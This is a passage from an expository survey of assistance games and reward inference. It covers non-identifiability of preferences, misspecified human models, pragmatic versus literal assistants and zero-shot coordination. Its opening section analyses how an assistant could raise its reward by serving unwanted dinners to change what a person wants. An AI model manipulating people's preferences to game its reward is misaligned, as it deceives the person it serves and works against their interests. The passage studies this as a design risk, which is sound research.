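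Besides the difficulty of computation, it is no longer clear what the assistant should maximise. Suppose an assistant cooks dinner for 30 days. Its soup turns out well 90 percent of the time and its sandwiches 60 percent. The human wants sandwiches at first, but five days of soup would make them want soup instead. A good dinner earns 1 if it is what the human wants and 0 otherwise.

| Whose wishes count | Always sandwiches | Always soup |
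|---|---|---|
| The human's on each day | 18 | 22.5 |
| The human's on the first day | 18 | 0 |
| The human's on the last day | 18 | 27 |

The usual formula for expected reward contains a single θ, so it doesn't determine which of these rows applies. Replacing θ with the goal at each step gives the first row, and the assistant with the highest expected reward then serves five unwanted dinners to make the person easier to please. A learning algorithm that received a rating after each dinner could discover this strategy by trial and error, without deliberate planning.

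Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive people, because the reward depends on the human's true goal and not on their feedback. That argument holds only if the assistant can't change the goal. Otherwise, the assistant can raise its reward by changing what the human wants instead of doing the task.

Using the first day's goal removes this incentive, but the assistant would then keep making sandwiches for someone who had naturally tired of them. The last day's goal depends on what the assistant does, so the assistant has no fixed goal to infer before it acts. A designer might instead use the goal the human would have had without the assistant's influence. This would allow for natural changes of mind, but nobody can observe that goal once the assistant has started cooking, and any help changes what a person experiences and perhaps what they come to like.

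## What happens when the assumed human is not the real one?

To infer a goal, an assistant needs a model of how people with that goal behave. The coordinator itself chooses the human's rule, Malik and colleagues assume that people foresee the assistant's plan, and Fern and colleagues rely on known habits. Real people won't match any of these models exactly. How much this matters depends on the kind of mismatch, and some mismatches are impossible to detect from behaviour.

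### Two spoons of salt

Suppose a person always puts two spoons of salt in the soup. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe such a person by a pair $(p,R)$. $R$ is the person's reward function, and the planner $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour, including any mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$, which many different pairs can produce.

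| What the human wants | How the human chooses | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Salty soup | Picks the best amount | Adds two spoons |
| Mild soup | Thinks a spoon holds half as much as it does | Adds two spoons |
| Anything but salty soup | Picks the worst amount | Adds two spoons |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a habit | Adds two spoons |

An assistant that takes over the salting should add two spoons in the first case but only one in the second. It might distinguish these cases by giving the human a spoon they know well. But no experiment of this kind can separate the first case from the third. For any planner $p$, define a reversed planner by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

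$$(-p)(-R)=p(R),$$

so a person with the opposite goal and the opposite planner behaves identically in every kitchen.

Every reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. So whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out strange planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and goal together, and reversing both adds almost nothing to that length. The habit explanation is about as short as possible, because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. A realistic account is probably longer, though the argument for this is informal, not a proof. Such an account would have to specify, for example, how strongly the last digits of someone's social security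 number affect what they will pay for wine or chocolate, an effect that psychologists have measured.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an assistant needs normative assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, which don't come from observing them. People routinely make such assumptions about each other. The Boltzmann-rational model also makes one. It assumes that people are more likely to take better actions, which rules out the reversed human. An assistant can also use other evidence, such as the reward it sees after each exchange in the games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues.

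With a normative assumption in place, an assistant can learn a lot about a human's goals by changing the human's surroundings. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) study an assistant that announces its policy and then observes the human's response. They prove that if the human responds optimally and the assistant can choose any effects for the human's actions, one well-chosen environment reveals the reward function, up to its scale and an added constant. In simulated mazes, an assistant that varied which doors it opened learned much more than one that kept watching the human in the same maze. It also learned much more when the human made random errors, though planning then became harder because the assistant may have no single policy that is best from every starting point.

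### When small errors stay small

Even if people are roughly rational, the assistant may be slightly wrong about how they choose. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that such a mistake can cause a large error in the inferred reward in the worst case, but that the error is limited under a further condition.

Hong and colleagues' worst case has continuous actions, such as pouring any amount of salt. Suppose the assistant sees someone pour 4.37 grams. That person might match the assistant's model almost perfectly, except that when they want bland soup, they are strangely drawn to exactly that amount. The attraction covers such a narrow range that it hardly changes their overall behaviour, but it makes the assistant's estimate of what they want badly wrong. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because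 the bias has to fall on the amount the assistant happens to observe.

Their positive result concerns an assistant that picks the goal parameters $\tilde\theta$ that best explain its data. If $\pi_H$ is the human's real policy and $\tilde\pi_H$ is the assumed one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_H(\cdot\mid s,\theta)\,\|\,\tilde\pi_H(\cdot\mid s,\theta)\big)\Big].$$

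Halving the error in the human model halves the upper bound on the expected squared error in the inferred goal θ. This holds when the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as θ changes, by at least $c$. Roughly, once an action starts to become less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again. This seems natural for many preferences, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where it fails.

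The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The assistant had to infer the pad's position. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of the players' actual behaviour into the assistant's model, its estimates improved steadily. This result is encouraging, though the hidden goal the assistant had to infer was only a single number.

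Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently the two rank policies, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the greatest possible distance. They prove the following for a Boltzmann-rational human.

| What the assistant gets wrong | Effect on the inferred reward function |
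|---|---|
| The human's β, by any amount | The ranking is still correct |
| The human's discount, however slightly | No guarantee of an error below 0.5 |
| The effects of actions, however slightly | No guarantee of an error below 0.5 |
| The human's action probabilities, however slightly | No guarantee of an error below 1 |

The last row reflects how easily a weak preference can be reversed. A human with β = 2 who values one dish 0.01 more than another chooses it 50.5 percent of the time. If the assistant estimates 49.5 percent from its data, it infers the opposite preference. The mistake does little harm if the human barely cares, but it matters if they care a great deal and choose erratically. The assistant can't tell these cases apart from behaviour, which depends only on β times the reward.

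The discount result relies on reward functions with large terms that cancel. If a human has discount γ, then for any function Φ, adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward of each step from $s$ to $s'$ doesn't change which behaviour is best. But if the assistant assumes a discount of 0.90 and the true one is 0.91, a term of size $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ is left over. Where Φ is 1,000, this term is ten times the reward for making the right dish.

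A list containing only sandwich and soup has no such reward functions. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible goals might prevent these failures, if the true goal stays in the set. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between parameters, since two reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. The two sets of theorems don't contradict each other. The more hopeful theorems fit tasks with a few well-understood goals better, while an assistant with almost no information about what people want will probably have the problems that Skalse and Abate describe.

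*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. It shows that when the expert is slightly mistaken about the goal, the learned reward carries over to new settings about as well as the expert's own behaviour would.

A wrong β can still make an assistant overconfident. In the kitchen's simple model with β = 2, a first tomato raises the probability of soup to 0.88. An assistant that wrongly assumes β = 10 would put that probability above 0.9999. It favours the more likely dish, but it estimates the chance of a mistake at about one in 22,000 instead of one in eight, so by its own estimate it has no reason to wait or ask.

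### Mistakes in a consistent direction

People's errors are often systematic. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various biases. Some biases made the goal easier to infer when the assistant knew about them. Assuming Boltzmann rationality for everyone harmed inference far more than the biases did. In one example, a short-sighted human takes a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. An assistant that expects foresight concludes that the two rewards are worth about the same.

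An assistant can also be wrong about the human's options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who has no real chance to judge the cheaper of two packages and picks the flashy one. A robot that doesn't know this infers a taste for flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, the human's choice looks like the worst option for their true goal, so the robot becomes more confident that the human has the opposite goal. Some of these errors do much less harm than others, so a designer who can't avoid error may be able to choose a safer one.

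*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) studies learning from human feedback that is misleading in a certain share of situations. If two reward functions differ only in those situations, no method can reliably tell them apart with a limited number of questions. A learner that can recognise those situations can overcome this barrier by asking about them.

### Testing mismatched pairs

In 2018, Malik and colleagues paired simulated humans with assistants designed for a different kind of human. The task was set in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. The pragmatic assistants were designed for a human who would try to teach them, and the literal ones were not. The table shows how often each pair made the right dish.

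| Human's actual behaviour | Pragmatic, expects no errors | Pragmatic, expects errors | Literal, expects no errors | Literal, expects errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| Teaches, with errors | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Acts alone, no errors | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Acts alone, with errors | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% | 41% |

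The human's behaviour made much more difference than the assistant's model, although designers can choose only the assistant. When the human taught, even a literal assistant that expected no errors almost always succeeded. The small differences in the third row are probably noise, since no assistant can do better than one with the correct model. Teaching had the same advantage in a follow-up with more kinds of human, including some who liked waiting for its own sake.

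Malik and colleagues therefore ran a pilot study to see whether people teach. Twelve people, most of them men with technical backgrounds, did a cooking task on a computer with a pragmatic assistant and a literal one. Participants had two steps and between two and five possible recipes. The pragmatic assistant was only marginally better overall (p = 0.08), and clearly better only with five recipes, but ten of the twelve participants preferred it to the literal one.

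Many participants said they behaved the same way with both assistants. One chose ingredients to "eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". This suggests that teaching comes naturally to some people, at least in short tasks. But the researchers had told participants which assistant was designed to be taught, and each person tried each combination of assistant and recipe count only once.

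### Should the assistant expect to be taught?

An assistant often can't know in advance whether someone is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that one mismatch is never worse than the other. If $U$ is the pair's expected payoff, then

$$U(\text{teaching},\text{pragmatic})\ge U(\text{teaching},\text{literal})\ge U(\text{solo},\text{literal})\ge U(\text{solo},\text{pragmatic}).$$

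Each step takes one line to prove. With a teaching human, the pragmatic assistant does at least as well as the literal one because it is the best response to teaching. With a literal assistant, the human does at least as well by teaching as by acting solo because teaching means adapting to that assistant. With a solo human, the literal assistant does at least as well as the pragmatic one because it is the best response to a human acting solo.

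The block-building task of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac shows how common teaching would have to be for the pragmatic assistant to do better than the literal one. Suppose people want the wide shape 20 percent of the time and nobody makes random errors. If a fraction $q$ of people teach, the literal assistant succeeds 80 percent of the time and the pragmatic assistant succeeds $60+40q$ percent of the time, so it does better only if more than half of people teach. If people want the wide shape only 10 percent of the time, more than three quarters have to teach.

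Milli and Dragan tested this with data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that another person would learn from their route and earn them a bonus. Milli and Dragan then gave the routes to simulated robots, which had to infer the reward function.

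The literal robot was more accurate for both groups, though the difference wasn't significant for the people who were trying to teach. The pragmatic robot had been better with simulated teachers who followed the standard model of teaching exactly, but only 70 percent of the real people asked to teach fitted that model better than the solo model. Simulating that mixture lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to about 90 percent, which would still have beaten the literal robot, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too. The people asked to teach were also teaching a person, and might teach a robot differently.

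A model that predicts people better won't necessarily fix this. Milli and Dragan prove it with a small dataset, which can be adapted to a kitchen. Suppose a human makes three sandwiches and six soups. They start two of the sandwiches by waiting and one with bread. They start two of the soups with bread and four with tomatoes. The assistant wrongly assumes that sandwiches and soups are equally likely.

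| Model of the soup cook | Chance of starting with bread | Belief in soup after bread |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Inaccurate | 2/3 | 0.67 |

The accurate model makes the observed moves four times as probable as the inaccurate one does. But two of the three meals that started with bread were soups, so the inaccurate model gives the better belief. Its error happens to cancel the error in the prior. Improving one part of an assistant's model can therefore make its inferences worse if another part is still wrong.

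In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied that people can learn to steer a pragmatic assistant. This is a good reason to prefer such an assistant if people can see their mistakes and try again, but a weaker one if they get only one attempt or the damage is permanent. The argument is based on theory and a simulated example, and whether real users would learn to steer the assistant is still an open question.

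### Working with a stranger

Even a human who wants to teach and an assistant that expects to be taught can fail if they haven't agreed on which actions signal which goals. In the two-step kitchen, eight openings allow perfect play, and two strangers can't work out from the rewards which one to use.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Two programs trained together will settle on one of the nine better levers, but different pairs may settle on different ones. Strangers who pick at random among the nine match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They do much better if both choose the tenth lever, the only one that stands out.

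Other-play trains a player with partners for whom the interchangeable parts of the game have been relabeled. A code that depends on arbitrary labels then stops working, so the player has to find one that a stranger could work out.

In the kitchen, using a tomato to signal soup is such a code, because tomatoes go into only one of the dishes. A wait that signals a sandwich is much harder to guess. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare their block convention to a focal point, a solution that people choose because it stands out, such as noon for a meeting with no agreed time. Knowing what a person would do alone helps both players see which signal stands out.

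*Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that players trained to avoid arbitrary conventions fail with partners who use them, and people use them constantly. For example, a regular kitchen partner may always tap the pot they want next.

When nothing in the task stands out, as with two identical pots, removing arbitrary codes leaves the players with no way to choose. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes using shared attention as the signal, so both players might choose the pot they are both looking at. Partners who meet often can also learn a convention through repeated play, though the known guarantees take effect very late. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained AssistanceZero with a model that imitated real builders, and it then helped people it had never met.

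### People who are still finding out what they want

In an assistance game, the human knows θ from the start, but someone choosing between two soups they have never tasted doesn't yet know which they prefer. Hong and colleagues studied a related case by simulating Lunar Lander players at different stages of training. The assistant's estimate of where the landing pad was improved as the players got better. However, these players already knew their goal and were only learning how to reach it.

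A different problem arises when the human is still learning their own preferences, because help can interrupt the learning. Suppose one soup is worth 1 to the human and the other 0.5, but they don't yet know which is which. If they try each once and then stick with the better one, ten dinners are worth 9.5. Suppose instead that an assistant assumes the first choice reflects a settled preference and makes that soup every night. Half the time it is the better soup, so ten dinners are worth 7.5 on average. The human may never complain, because they have nothing to compare it with. The assistant would do better to offer the other soup once, but that makes sense only if its model allows for a human who is still learning.

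Some people may have no complete ranking of their options for an assistant to discover. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models assistance as a signalling game in which the assistant is unsure about both the human's taste and how erratically they choose. In the basic version, the assistant doesn't know which utility function a person has, but the model assumes that they have a single one and can therefore compare any two options. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to this assumption in assistance games generally. Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, it argues that if some values can't be measured against each other, the utility function that the assistant is trying to learn doesn't exist.

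A difference between the assumed human and the real one can change what help is appropriate. Suppose someone keeps wavering between a job near their family and a better-paid one far away. Under a Boltzmann model, the wavering means they are nearly indifferent, so the assistant expects a small raise to decide it. But if the person can't compare the two jobs, a small raise may not help them choose. If every goal the assistant considers assigns an exact exchange rate between family and money, then all of those goals are wrong for this person.
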